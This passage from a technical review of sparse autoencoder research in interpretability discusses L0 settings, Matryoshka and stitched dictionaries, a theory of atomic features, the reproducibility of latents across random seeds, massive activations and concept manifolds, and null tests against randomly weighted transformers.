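A dictionary can have enough latents and still mix features if too few latents can be active at once. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, simulated 50 features in 100 dimensions, with an average of 11 active per input, and trained BatchTopK autoencoders with 50 latents. At an L0 of 11, the autoencoder recovered the features exactly. At an L0 of 18, some latents mixed features, but many were still correct. At an L0 of 5, mixing affected every latent.

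They then limited the true dictionary to five active latents per input. Its squared error was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the incorrect dictionary trained at that L0. When too few latents can be active, mixtures of correlated features reconstruct the input better than the true features do. Researchers usually compare autoencoders by reconstruction error at a given L0, as they have with TopK, gated and JumpReLU designs, and by that standard they would reject the true dictionary.

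Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that when the L0 is set below its true value, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the error. In a smaller simulation with a true L0 of 2, they started training from the correct dictionary with the L0 set to 1.8, and training moved the dictionary away from the correct one. When the L0 started too low, raising it later didn't fully repair the dictionary, but starting too high and then lowering it worked.

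Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model, so the researchers looked in the dictionary itself for signs of a wrong L0. If the same features are mixed into several latents, those latents should have similar decoder vectors. In the simulation, the average absolute cosine between all pairs of decoder vectors was lowest at the true L0.

On Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, the average rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Classifiers trained on a few latents at a time also did best with dictionaries near that point. In one Gemma layer, the average was nearly flat over a wide range above 200, so it is more useful for ruling out low values of L0 than for finding the best one. At an L0 of 750, some latents seemed to get cleaner while others got worse, which suggests that no single L0 suits every latent.

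Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most dictionaries in use have too low an L0, since values under 100 are very common. The Qwen-Scope dictionaries, with a k of 50 or 100, fall in this range. The figure of 200 comes from two small models and may not apply to others, but there is no obvious reason to expect larger models to have fewer active features.

This also matters for steering, because clamping a latent that mixes several features pushes the activation along all of them at once, possibly in a combination that never occurs on ordinary text.

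### Matryoshka autoencoders

Bussmann and colleagues tried to remove the reward for absorption by changing the loss. A Matryoshka autoencoder, named after Russian nesting dolls, contains several nested dictionaries, each of which has to reconstruct the activation without help from the larger ones:

loss = ‖y − ŷ₁‖² + ‖y − ŷ₂‖² + … + ‖y − ŷₙ‖²

Here ŷ₁ uses only the latents in the smallest dictionary, ŷ₂ uses those and the next group, and ŷₙ uses all of them. The main experiment used five dictionaries of 2,048 to 65,536 latents.

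Suppose the smallest dictionary contains the S latent but not the "short" latent. If the S latent doesn't fire on "short", the smallest dictionary reconstructs none of p + c, and its squared error is 2. If the S latent fires, the error is 1. Absorption therefore increases the reconstruction error, which it didn't do in an ordinary autoencoder.

In a small model trained on children's stories, an ordinary dictionary with 300 latents had one for female words, including "she", "girl" and names such as "Lily". In an ordinary dictionary with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", which now had its own latent. A Matryoshka dictionary with 25,000 latents also had a latent for "Lily", but its latent for female names still fired on "Lily".

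On Gemma 2 2B, at an L0 of 40, nesting cut the absorption rate from 0.49 to 0.05. The Matryoshka dictionary needed one latent per letter on average, while the ordinary one needed three. It also did better when researchers tried to remove one concept without affecting others. But it explained 70% of the variance instead of 72%, and took about 50% longer to train.

Nesting also has a less visible drawback, which is hedging. Small dictionaries hedge more, and the inner dictionaries are small, so Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso argue that nesting reduces absorption but increases hedging. Hedging adds some of the child feature to the parent's encoder row, while absorption subtracts it, so they reduced the weight of the inner losses to make the two errors partly cancel. In a simulation with one parent and three children, a weight of 0.25 gave nearly the right answer. On Gemma 2 2B, weighting each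 level 0.75 times as much as the next larger one improved most of their measures, but they don't expect one setting to balance every pair of features.

Nesting also doesn't determine which dictionary is right. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that nesting doesn't guarantee the same latents across training runs or sparsity levels.

### Stitching dictionaries together

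If splitting and composition depend on the size of the dictionary, there may be no correct size. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* whether latents could be canonical, which they define as unique, complete and impossible to break down further.

To test completeness, they moved latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one, a method they call stitching. They used eight dictionaries for GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and two for Gemma 2 2B. For each latent in the larger dictionary, they found the most similar decoder vector in the smaller one. On GPT-2, they called a latent "novel" if its cosine similarity to that vector was below 0.7. Adding a novel latent usually improved the smaller dictionary's reconstruction, so it carried information that the smaller one lacked. Adding a latent that wasn't novel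 usually made the reconstruction worse, because the same information then appeared twice, so these latents had to replace their counterparts instead.

Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest GPT-2 dictionary, 657 had no close match in the smallest. One of them fired on "make sure", and its cosine similarity to the nearest latent in the smallest dictionary was about 0.3. The researchers could move gradually from 768 latents to 12,288 by adding the latents that had no close match and swapping the rest in groups. On average, both kinds of step improved the reconstruction.

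Some latents in the larger dictionaries resembled combinations of latents in the smaller one. Suppose a model represents three colors and three shapes. Six latents can describe any colored shape, with two active at a time. With nine latents, one for each combination, only one has to be active at a time, so a sparsity rule favors a "blue square" latent over separate "blue" and "square" latents, even if the model handles color and shape separately.

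To look for such combinations, the researchers trained a second autoencoder on the decoder vectors of a GPT-2 dictionary with 49,152 latents. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 latents and used about four for each decoder vector. It broke down the latent for Albert Einstein into parts for science, famous people, space, Germany, electricity and words that start with a capital E. Absorption would predict the last of these. Given only the descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts also resembled the latents of a small dictionary trained directly on GPT-2.

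Leask and colleagues conclude that small dictionaries are incomplete, large ones contain features that combine simpler ones, and no size gives a canonical list. They recommend choosing a size to suit the task. They say they don't know whether canonical units exist.

The evidence for incompleteness is strong, since adding the missing latents improved the reconstruction. The evidence about composition is weaker. The parts that the meta-SAE found explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder vectors, which leaves much of each latent unexplained. The model can also use a direction as a unit even if that direction is close to a sum of others. And the GPT-2 dictionaries, including the one with 98,304 latents, all had an L0 between 35 and 44, so the compositions could come from too low an L0 instead of from the dictionary's size.

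### The theory of atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that there is a single correct list of features and that dictionaries approach it as they grow. They postulate a strict version of the linear representation hypothesis, in which the model's representation of every input is exactly a weighted sum z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … of fixed unit vectors called atoms. There are M atoms, and on any input at most K of the weights zᵢ are positive and the rest are zero. The atoms must also satisfy the lower half of the restricted isometry condition, so that no two sparse codes give the same vector.

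Their uniqueness theorem also assumes that every set of K atoms occurs together on some inputs, with varied enough strengths. It applies to any other dictionary that meets the same isometry condition and describes every input exactly. No such dictionary can do this with fewer than K active directions at a time. If it has M directions and uses at most K at a time, it must contain the same atoms, possibly in a different order. If it has fewer than M directions, it must use at least 2K of them on some input.

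The researchers compare this to inventing words. Someone who often sees a tree beside a sidewalk could save space with the word "sidewalktree", but would then need a second word, "nosidewalk", to describe a tree in a field. If things appear in enough different combinations, separate words take less space.

Real dictionaries are too small to hold every atom and have some error, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly. The recovery principle does. Let pᵢ be the share of training inputs on which atom i is active, and let T(m) be the sum of these shares for all atoms that rank below the m most common ones. A dictionary of size m, trained with the right K to nearly the lowest possible error, recovers atom i whenever

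pᵢ ≥ C × T(m)

for a constant C that doesn't depend on m. As m grows, T(m) shrinks and rarer atoms pass the threshold. The principle requires that no atom always accompany another, but a further theorem covers families in which a child always comes with its parent. The researchers have checked their results in the proof assistant Lean.

The theory leads to three predictions. Many latents in a small dictionary should reappear in every larger one. Dictionaries trained on different text datasets should share latents for features common in both datasets. Large enough dictionaries should have latents for both parent and child features, so a parent that disappears through splitting should return.

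Peng and colleagues tested these on two embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, which turn a whole text into a single vector. They trained TopK dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 latents on vectors from 90 million texts, and counted two latents as a match if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

In the dictionaries with 4,096 latents, 73% of the latents for the Gemini model and 69% for the Nemotron model matched a latent in each of the five larger dictionaries when the researchers compared directions. When they compared activations, 60% and 66% did. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that latents simply keep splitting as dictionaries grow.

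To test how much the latents depend on the training data, they trained dictionaries with 16,384 latents on five collections of text, including one built from Wikipedia and one without it. Any two dictionaries for the same model shared between 26% and 59% of their latents. The directions found by principal component analysis, an older method, overlapped by at most 15% and typically by about 1%. The dictionaries do agree in part, but even in the best case, about two-fifths of the latents in one had no match in the other. Someone listing features from a single collection of text would miss many that they would find in another, as the theory predicts.

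For the third prediction, they used letter prefixes, cities and biological species. On average, recovery was highest in the two largest dictionaries at every level of these hierarchies. The table gives the share of examples with each two-letter prefix on which the main latent for "starts with a" fired in the Gemini dictionaries:

| Latents | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
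| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

Peng and colleagues explain the dip with "molecules", which are latents that combine several atoms. For example, the atoms might be "pet", "dog" and "cat". With room for one latent, the best direction is mostly "pet" and fires on the whole family. With room for two, the best pair is "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", so no latent fires on all pets. With room for three, each atom can have its own latent. On this account, absorption and splitting occur at intermediate dictionary sizes.

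### How far the evidence for atoms goes

The dip and return are weaker evidence about size than they look, because the researchers also changed the number of active latents. The dictionary with 2,048 latents had 32 active at a time, and the one with 131,072 had 128. When the researchers allowed 128 in the smaller dictionaries too, the dip disappeared. They acknowledge that splitting may come mainly from too tight a limit on active latents, which agrees with Chanin and Garriga-Alonso. This explanation could also reconcile the theory with the results of Leask and colleagues, who never tried a large dictionary with many active latents.

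The theorem about parents and children also makes an assumption that rules out exact absorption. For any number λ,

z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ = (z₁ + λz₂)a₁ + z₂(a₂ − λa₁)

If a₁ is the parent and a₂ the child, λ = −1 gives full absorption, with the merged direction a₂ + a₁ and a parent strength of z₁ − z₂. Strengths can't be negative, so this works only if the child is never stronger than its parent. Peng and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the child is sometimes stronger. But in the simulation by Chanin and colleagues where the parent's strength varied, the child was sometimes stronger and partial absorption still happened. That autoencoder used an L1 penalty instead of the correct K, so the result doesn't contradict the theorem, but it suggests that ordinary training can produce absorption under the theorem's conditions.

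The account of molecules is partly circular. The researchers treat the latents of their largest dictionary as stand-ins for atoms and describe the latents of smaller dictionaries as combinations of them. For example, a 4,096-latent dictionary has one latent that mixes the word "transform", the Transformers films and electrical transformers, while the largest dictionary has a separate latent for each. This shows that the largest dictionary is finer, but a still larger one might split those latents too.

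The postulate is the biggest assumption. It requires an exact sparse code on every input, which is a robust decomposition with no error. The uniqueness theorem shows that if such a code exists, and the inputs are varied enough, it is essentially the only efficient one. The theorem gives no reason to think that such a code exists, and Peng and colleagues concede that such a strong conclusion could count as evidence against the postulate. The nonlinear error that Engels and colleagues found in Gemma and Llama dictionaries is also evidence against an exact code, at least for those models. The matches between dictionaries can't show whether an exact code exists, because a code that was only roughly right on ordinary text could also produce them.

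The recovery principle also predicts fewer persistent latents than the experiments found. If the i-th most common atom occurs in proportion to 1/i², the guaranteed number of recovered atoms grows only with the square root of the dictionary's size. For 4,096 latents, the guarantee is 64 atoms times an unknown constant, but nearly 3,000 latents persisted. Simulations also recovered far more atoms than the principle guarantees. The theory correctly predicts that many latents persist, but it doesn't explain why the share is about 70%.

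Other programs use the vectors from both test models for search and comparison, whereas in the earlier cases the model's own later layers compute with the residual stream. The matches are therefore not evidence that a model uses the atoms in its own computation. Peng and colleagues name residual streams as a natural next step. A good test would be to train large residual-stream dictionaries at several values of L0 and check whether the missing parents return and latents like the one for Einstein still break into parts.

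Even if the theory holds there, dictionaries would recover the most common atoms first, much as the Sonnet dictionaries had latents for common names before rare ones. A dictionary could therefore be stable across sizes and datasets and still lack a rare feature that matters for safety.

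## The same training run with different random seeds: latents change, subspaces persist

When two dictionaries of the same size are trained on the same activations with the same settings, only their random initial weights differ, so dictionary size and training text can't explain any differences in their latents. If there is one correct list of latents and training finds it, both runs should end with that list. Agreement across seeds is the third requirement for a robust decomposition, and several groups have tested it.

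### Matching latents across runs

Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained TopK autoencoders with 32,768 latents on the output of one MLP in Pythia-160M. Every run used the same eight billion tokens in the same order. Latents have no fixed order, and the fifth latent in one run may correspond to the twenty-thousandth in another, so the researchers first had to pair latents across runs.

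The simplest rule gives each latent the partner with the highest cosine similarity, but two latents can then end up with the same partner. Suppose that one run has latents A₁ and A₂, the other has B₁ and B₂, and the cosines are:

| | B₁ | B₂ |
|---|---|---|
| A₁ | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| A₂ | 0.85 | 0.10 |

Both A₁ and A₂ are closest to B₁. If each latent must have its own partner, pairing A₁ with B₁ leaves A₂ with B₂, for a total of 1.00. Pairing A₁ with B₂ and A₂ with B₁ gives 1.65. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total.

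Paulo and Belrose ran the algorithm once on the encoder rows and once on the decoder vectors. They called a latent shared if it had the same partner in both pairings and both cosines were at least 0.7. Two runs on Pythia-160M shared 42% of their latents. For a dictionary of about 131,000 latents on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

A cosine of 0.7 is an angle of about 46 degrees, so the rule allows fairly loose matches. But it's still far above chance, since in Pythia-160M's 768 dimensions, the closest of 32,768 random directions would typically have a cosine of only about 0.15. Most pairs were either close or nearly unrelated, so the threshold doesn't split one broad group in two.

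The share of latents without a counterpart fell only slowly with more runs. With nine runs, about 35% of the latents in one run had no counterpart in any of the other eight. A curve that levelled off above zero fitted the decline much better than one that fell to zero.

Latents without a counterpart in the other run were less interpretable on average, but some had accurate descriptions. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Given this description, a language model predicted with 86.5% accuracy whether the latent would fire on a passage. The latent paired with it in the other run had a cosine similarity to it of only 0.10 and responded to something else. Anyone who listed the model's features from that other run alone would probably have missed this one.

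Agreement between seeds fell as Paulo and Belrose enlarged the dictionary or let more latents be active, and rose with longer training. On GPT-2, ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK ones. They attribute the disagreement to the loss function, which has many local minima where training can stop. They conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activations rather than a complete list of the features the model uses.

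### Consistency scores near 0.80

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, are more optimistic. They also pair latents one to one, but then average the cosines of the n pairs of decoder vectors, ignoring signs:

score = (|cos₁| + |cos₂| + … + |cosₙ|) / n

With TopK autoencoders, they reached 0.82 on Pythia-160M's residual stream and 0.79 on Gemma 2 2B's.

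These scores are average cosines, so they don't show what share of latents matched. With a score of 0.80, all pairs would pass the 0.7 threshold if each had a cosine of 0.8, but only half would pass if half had a cosine of 1.0 and the rest 0.6. In one comparison on Pythia-160M, 83% of pairs had a cosine of at least 0.58, so agreement seems to have been higher than in Paulo and Belrose's dictionaries. The average cosine was 0.51 for the rarest group of latents and 0.96 for the most frequent group.

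Song and colleagues trained each design at several levels of sparsity and reported the level with the highest consistency score. For TopK on Pythia-160M, that was k = 20, the smallest of the six values they tried. Such a small k is worrying because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that latents mix correlated features when too few can be active. Training on correlated data favors these mixtures, so the same ones could appear in every run. Song and colleagues also warn that high consistency with poor reconstruction may mean k is too small.

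Disagreement can be misleading too. In one of their simulations, the data contained 80 true features and the autoencoder had 160 latents. The latents that best matched the true features had an average cosine similarity of 0.95 with them, but two runs had a consistency score of only 0.77 because their spare latents differed, even though each run had recovered nearly all the features.

The ranking of designs also depends on how stability is scored. Standard ReLU autoencoders came last on both models, at 0.47 and 0.57, although Paulo and Belrose had found them more stable than TopK. Song and colleagues attribute the low score on Pythia-160M to a large group of latents that rarely fire and rarely match across seeds. These latents lower the score because it is an average over the whole dictionary.

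They also offer a theoretical reason to expect agreement, which is one of the theorems that let sparse and varied enough codes determine the dictionary. This one requires both dictionaries to reconstruct a certain set of k-sparse activations perfectly. For n latents, the set contains

k × (number of ways to choose k latents from n)²

codes. With a k of 20 and 16,384 latents, that is about 10¹³³, so the theorem can't guarantee agreement for any real training run. A smaller set might be enough in practice, but real dictionaries don't reconstruct perfectly either.

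### Ninety-six runs on GPT-2

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK dictionaries on GPT-2's residual stream, each with 16,384 latents and a k of 64. They defined a latent's reappearance rate as the fraction of the other 95 runs that had a decoder vector with a cosine of at least 0.7 to that latent's own.

On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. This is also the average share of one run's latents that have a match in another run, so we can compare it directly with the 42% and 30% figures. Just over half the latents were stable (reappearing in at least 95% of the other runs), and about 10% were unstable (reappearing in 5% or fewer).

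| Study | Activations | Latents | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, MLP output | about 131,000 | Encoder and decoder match | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M, MLP output | 32,768 | Encoder and decoder match | 42% |
| *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* | GPT-2, residual stream | 3,072 | Decoder match | 47% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, residual stream | 16,384 | Decoder match | 75% |
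| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M, residual stream | 16,384 | Average decoder cosine | 0.82 |

Part of the gap between 30% and 75% probably comes from the matching rule. Gerasimov and colleagues ignore the encoder, so two latents with similar decoder vectors count as a match even if they fire on different inputs. Their rule also allows two latents to share a partner, but they found nearly the same matches with a one-to-one rule.

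Stability also depends on the model and the size of the dictionary. Paulo and Belrose found less agreement between seeds in larger dictionaries, but the effect of size varies. In the GPT-2 layer that Gerasimov and colleagues studied most, the share of stable latents barely changed when the dictionary grew from 16,384 to 65,536 latents. In one layer of Pythia-160M, the same increase raised the share of unstable latents from 6% to 47%.

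The amount of training data may explain why the table's two decoder-match results for GPT-2 differ so much. The dictionaries behind the 47% were trained on five million tokens, reused many times, while Gerasimov and colleagues used a billion. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared Gemma 2 2B dictionaries trained on less data with one trained on 500 million tokens. The share of BatchTopK latents with a strict match rose from 2% at five million tokens to 29% at 50 million, although reconstruction was already close to its final level. A flat reconstruction curve therefore doesn't show that the latents have settled. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* reports an extreme case, in which reconstruction seemed to have converged while the decoder vectors of different runs were hardly more alike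 than random ones.

More data doesn't remove the problem entirely. Gerasimov and colleagues trained on up to 10 billion tokens, and the share of unstable latents levelled off at about 8%.

These tests are also fairly easy to pass, because in most of them every run sees the same data in the same order. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained their dictionaries this way in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, and think it probably makes the runs easier to match. So 30% and 75% can both be right for the dictionaries and matching rules that produced them, but neither applies to sparse autoencoders in general.

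### Which latents reappear

In the GPT-2 dictionaries, stable latents contribute more than unstable ones to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions. Gerasimov and colleagues switched off random groups of stable latents, and random groups of unstable latents that were four times as large. Switching off the unstable latents did much less damage to both, although the larger groups should more than make up for unstable latents firing less often (on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable latents).

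Unstable latents mostly respond to spelling, such as the letters "Tro" at the start of a word, while stable ones more often respond to phrases or grammar, such as "no longer" and similar negations. The word "substring" appears in 39% of the descriptions of unstable latents and 11% for stable ones. GPT-5 could tell the two kinds apart 88% of the time from the descriptions alone.

This is reassuring if the goal is to summarize what the model usually does, but less so if the goal is a complete list, because rare latents have little effect on an average.

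Gerasimov and colleagues then looked at the unstable decoder vectors as a group. The directions that best capture the unstable vectors of one run captured those of other runs almost as well. A simple classifier trained to recognize unstable vectors in one run also worked nearly as well on another. The individual latents changed between runs, but they came from the same part of activation space.

To see how this could happen, the researchers built artificial activations in 32 dimensions from 100 features. Eighty of the features pointed in general directions, and the other 20 all lay in one plane. Different runs recovered the 80 almost perfectly. Latents in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the plane itself matched across runs far better than chance. With 20 features crowded into two dimensions, many different sets of latents can do about equally well, and the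 random start determines which set training finds.

In GPT-2, though, the shared region is much larger than a plane. By the researchers' measure, the unstable vectors spread over roughly 450 to 500 dimensions, about 60% of the number in the residual stream. A random subspace of 450 dimensions would contain 59% of the squared length of an average vector, so some overlap between runs is inevitable. The classifier is better evidence that the region is the same across runs. The researchers also say they haven't shown that every unstable latent arises this way.

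They tried to build a more stable dictionary by pooling latents from many runs, removing near-duplicates and keeping the 16,384 that reappeared most often. After brief further training, this dictionary explained about as much variance as an ordinary one and had far fewer unstable latents. But the further training made some of the latents less reproducible again, which suggests that unstable directions help reconstruction.

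### One direction, many codes

Researchers often measure a latent's importance by how much the model's loss rises when they set that latent to zero in the reconstruction. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports that in seven of ten models, the most important latents were less likely than others to reappear in another run. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important latents had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random.

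This happens because early MLP layers in transformers write very large values into a few entries of the residual stream, often at the first token, and attention heads then attend heavily to those tokens. As a result, a single direction can hold nearly all the variance in a middle layer, about 97% in GPT-2 and 99.9% in Qwen 2.5 7B. This direction is easy to find, but a dictionary can reconstruct it in many ways.

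Let v be the dominant direction and u any direction perpendicular to it, both with length 1. A dictionary could contain v itself. It could also contain the pair

d₁ = ½v + 0.87u

d₂ = ½v − 0.87u

which also have length 1, after rounding. If both latents fire at strength s, the parts along u cancel and the sum is exactly sv. Another run could use a different perpendicular direction u′ in place of u. If u and u′ are perpendicular to each other, each latent in the second pair has a cosine of only 0.25 with each latent in the first. Both runs then reconstruct the activation perfectly and share no latents.

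The example also shows why such latents look so important. If we set d₁ to zero, the reconstruction loses half of its component along v, and the part of d₂ along u no longer cancels. Three-quarters of the squared error is along u, where the original activation has no component. The researchers tested this on the top 50 latents in GPT-2, Qwen 2.5 7B and two Pythia models. Removing only the part of each latent outside the dominant direction raised the loss 88% to 100% as much as removing the whole latent.

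Only about 1% of the live latents take part in rebuilding the dominant direction this way, but they are concentrated at the top of the ranking. Across all latents, importance correlated only weakly with reappearance (0.11 to 0.19). This is why the result doesn't contradict Gerasimov and colleagues, who compared large random groups.

An L1 penalty removes most of the freedom. In the example, the penalty is s for a single latent along v and 2s for the pair. The TopK loss doesn't depend on the strengths, so it is the same for both codes. Adding an L1 penalty to TopK autoencoders for GPT-2 raised the share of top-50 latents that reappeared from 6% to 95%, while sparsity and reconstruction changed by less than 1%. In ordinary ReLU autoencoders, which already have this penalty, the share was at least 95% in every model tested. So the penalty that causes shrinkage also helps different runs learn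 the same directions.

### How a dominant direction hides errors

The dominant direction also distorts explained variance. Let w be its share of the variance, e₁ the fraction of that share which the dictionary misses, and e₂ the fraction it misses of everything else. Then

total unexplained = w × e₁ + (1 − w) × e₂

Dictionaries reconstruct the dominant direction almost perfectly, so e₁ is close to zero. Dropping that term and dividing by 1 − w gives

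e₂ = total unexplained / (1 − w)

The error in everything else is therefore 1/(1 − w) times the reported error. This formula matched the measured errors to within 0.2%.

For Qwen 2.5 7B, the factor is about 890. The dictionary explained 99.96% of the variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction. A dictionary with only two latents, v and −v, could explain 99.9% of the variance while carrying almost no information about the text.

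A repair called bypass removes the dominant direction before training and adds it back to the reconstruction afterwards. In the models where the most important latents had reappeared less often than average, bypass raised the share of the top 50 that reappeared from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. It also reduced the error outside the dominant direction, by 34% in Qwen 2.5 7B but by less than 5% in the other models. The gain for Qwen makes sense because an ordinary dictionary used about 63 of its 64 active latents for the dominant direction on tokens with massive activations. For an existing dictionary, it's enough to exclude latents partly aligned with the dominant direction from the ranking. With those latents excluded, 77.5% of GPT-2's top 50 reappeared.

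Bypass changes which latents rank highest, but it doesn't make the whole dictionary reproducible. In GPT-2, 47% of all latents had a match before bypass and 44% after it.

The figure of 47 out of 50 also depends on measuring importance by setting latents to zero. When the researchers instead replaced each active latent's strength with another positive strength from the same latent, 83% of GPT-2's top 50 reappeared even without bypass, but only 27.5% did in Pythia-1.4B. So the way importance is measured explains part of the effect in GPT-2, but the problem remains in Pythia-1.4B.

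### Circles and curves

A dictionary has a similar freedom when a concept spans more than one direction. In 2024, Joshua Engels and colleagues described how language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, with Sunday next to both Saturday and Monday. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026), Bhalla, Fel and colleagues found such a circle in Llama 3.1 8B, along with curved arrangements for colors, temperatures and ages. They call these shapes manifolds, meaning smooth curves or surfaces that take up only a few dimensions. When they moved an activation gradually from the average point for Wednesday toward the one for Thursday, the model's predictions also changed smoothly, which suggests that the model uses the arrangement.

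The triangle dictionary, whose three directions cover a whole plane, shows why different runs might learn different latents for a circular concept. If we rotate the triangle by 60 degrees, it still covers the plane, and the training loss stays the same as long as the concept takes every value around the circle equally often. But each new direction is 60 degrees from the nearest old one, which gives a cosine of 0.5, so the two dictionaries have no latents in common under the 0.7 rule.

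The rule can also make runs look more alike than they are. A cosine threshold of 0.7 allows an angle of up to about 46 degrees. If the triangle is turned at random, each new direction is at most 60 degrees from the nearest original one, so about 76% of random turns would count as complete agreement.

The choice of latents is less free for the seven days of the week, because a larger dictionary can give each day its own latent and use only one at a time. Temperature and color vary continuously, so they have no such natural choice of latents.

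Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways for a dictionary to represent a manifold. In capture, the same small group of latents fires at every point and together covers the whole shape. In shattering, each latent covers its own piece. In dilution, many latents overlap, and no small group of them covers the whole shape. They trained five kinds of autoencoder on Llama 3.1 8B and found mostly dilution. For calendar years, some latents fired on years with a particular last digit, while others responded to particular decades. Any one of these latents, viewed alone, would be hard to recognize as part of a representation of time.

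To group the latents that cover pieces of the same shape, the researchers looked for latents whose firing depends on each other. Latents for neighboring pieces may fire together, while those for separate pieces tend not to. This method recovered groups for colors and temperatures, and an unexpected one for how uncertain a scientific measurement is. Comparing decoder vectors didn't recover the known groups, because the vectors for different parts of a shape can point in very different directions.

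### Whether the unit should be larger than a direction

Bhalla and colleagues think this geometry explains why dictionaries change with the seed. If many sets of latents can cover the same curve, different runs can give different but equally valid decompositions. They attribute the disagreement to reading latents as separate concepts, not to a failure of the autoencoder.

The argument defends the autoencoder's reconstruction better than the list of latents. Even if two runs both preserved the geometry of color perfectly, a latent for teal in one of them wouldn't be enough to show that the model has a feature for teal. A claim that colors lie on a certain curved surface could be true whichever run we used. Single directions therefore look like the wrong unit for curved concepts. Bhalla and colleagues largely accept this. They want new methods that look for geometric objects directly, and they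 call grouping latents after training an unreliable workaround.

It is less clear that curves explain most of the disagreement between seeds. Bhalla and colleagues argue from the shape of the representations and don't compare the pieces that different seeds produce. The unstable latents in GPT-2 also seem hard to explain this way, because they mostly respond to fragments of words, which don't obviously lie along any curve.

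Lim and colleagues found more direct evidence against a simple version of the explanation. In dictionaries for Pythia-70M, latents with many close neighbors were more likely to reappear than isolated ones. Lim and colleagues had expected the reverse, which is what should happen if latents are unstable because they can rotate within a shared region. Crowding also predicted stability better than any of the other five statistics they tested, including how often a latent fires.

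In a crowded region some latent will always pass the 0.7 threshold, as in the turned triangle, so they also compared when the matched latents fired. The median correlation was 0.90 between matched latents and at most 0.03 for the second-closest candidates, so most of the matches were real. The result also makes it less likely that loose matching accounts for much of the agreement in the other studies. It doesn't rule out shared subspaces, because close neighbors are only one sign of them, and the 20 crowded features in the simulation by Gerasimov and colleagues did reappear less often.

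The right unit may differ by case. One direction handled separately is enough for massive activations, and a plane would do for the days of the week. But the unstable part of GPT-2's dictionary covers hundreds of dimensions, too many for anyone to read as a single feature. It would have to break down into smaller groups that are the same in every run. Researchers could test for this by grouping the latents in each run separately, then checking whether the groups match across runs even where the individual latents don't.

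## Random models and random dictionaries as controls

Two runs of the same training can produce different latents that both look interpretable, so it is unclear how much a good score depends on the model. Researchers can check this with a null test, in which they score something that could not have learned what the score is meant to detect. If it scores about as well, a high score is not evidence of learning.

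Researchers can build a control either by randomising the language model and training an ordinary autoencoder on it, or by keeping the real model and randomising part of the autoencoder.

### Transformers with random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained TopK autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They also trained them on three randomised versions of the models:

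- the model with its initial weights, from before any training
- the model with random numbers in every weight matrix, matched to the mean and variance of the trained weights
- the same, but with the trained input and output vectors for each token left in place

In one control, the trained model received a new random vector in place of each input token, so the same word had a different vector every time it appeared.

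They scored the latents with automated descriptions, as the 2023 studies did, but the language model only had to judge from each description whether the latent fires on marked tokens. On Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained and randomised models overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The trained and randomised models differed more at the smallest sizes. This fits an earlier result from Bricken and colleagues, who found a clear difference in scores between a trained one-layer transformer and a random one.

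The latents themselves were different. In the untrained Pythia-6.9B, one latent fired on the word "trainers" and another on "papers". To measure this, Heap and colleagues calculated how widely each latent's activation spreads over different tokens. If pₜ is the share that falls on token t, the entropy is

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

A latent that fires only on "trainers" has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has an entropy of ln 8, or about 2.1. In trained models the average entropy rose from layer to layer. In randomised models it was usually lower, and the latents did not become more complex in later layers. The control's latents had high entropy, but none could be described. Only the trained model had latents that fired on many tokens and still matched their descriptions.

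A random network can produce single-word latents because each word enters it as the same vector every time. If the input is Dz, where z is a sparse code, multiplying it by any matrix W gives (WD)z, which has the same code but new directions. Random linear layers therefore preserve the sparse structure of language. In small experiments, random networks with a ReLU even made some data easier to reconstruct sparsely. Heap and colleagues leave open which of these two effects matters more in transformers.

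They do not conclude that autoencoders find nothing in trained models. A commenter in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* reports that Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and other interpretability researchers accepted the results but thought the scoring method partly explained them. The entropy results support that reading, since a simple additional measure distinguished the trained models from the random ones. But a latent for "trainers" in a random model really is monosemantic, so even correctly finding that a latent is monosemantic is not evidence that the model learned anything.

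### Synthetic data with a known answer
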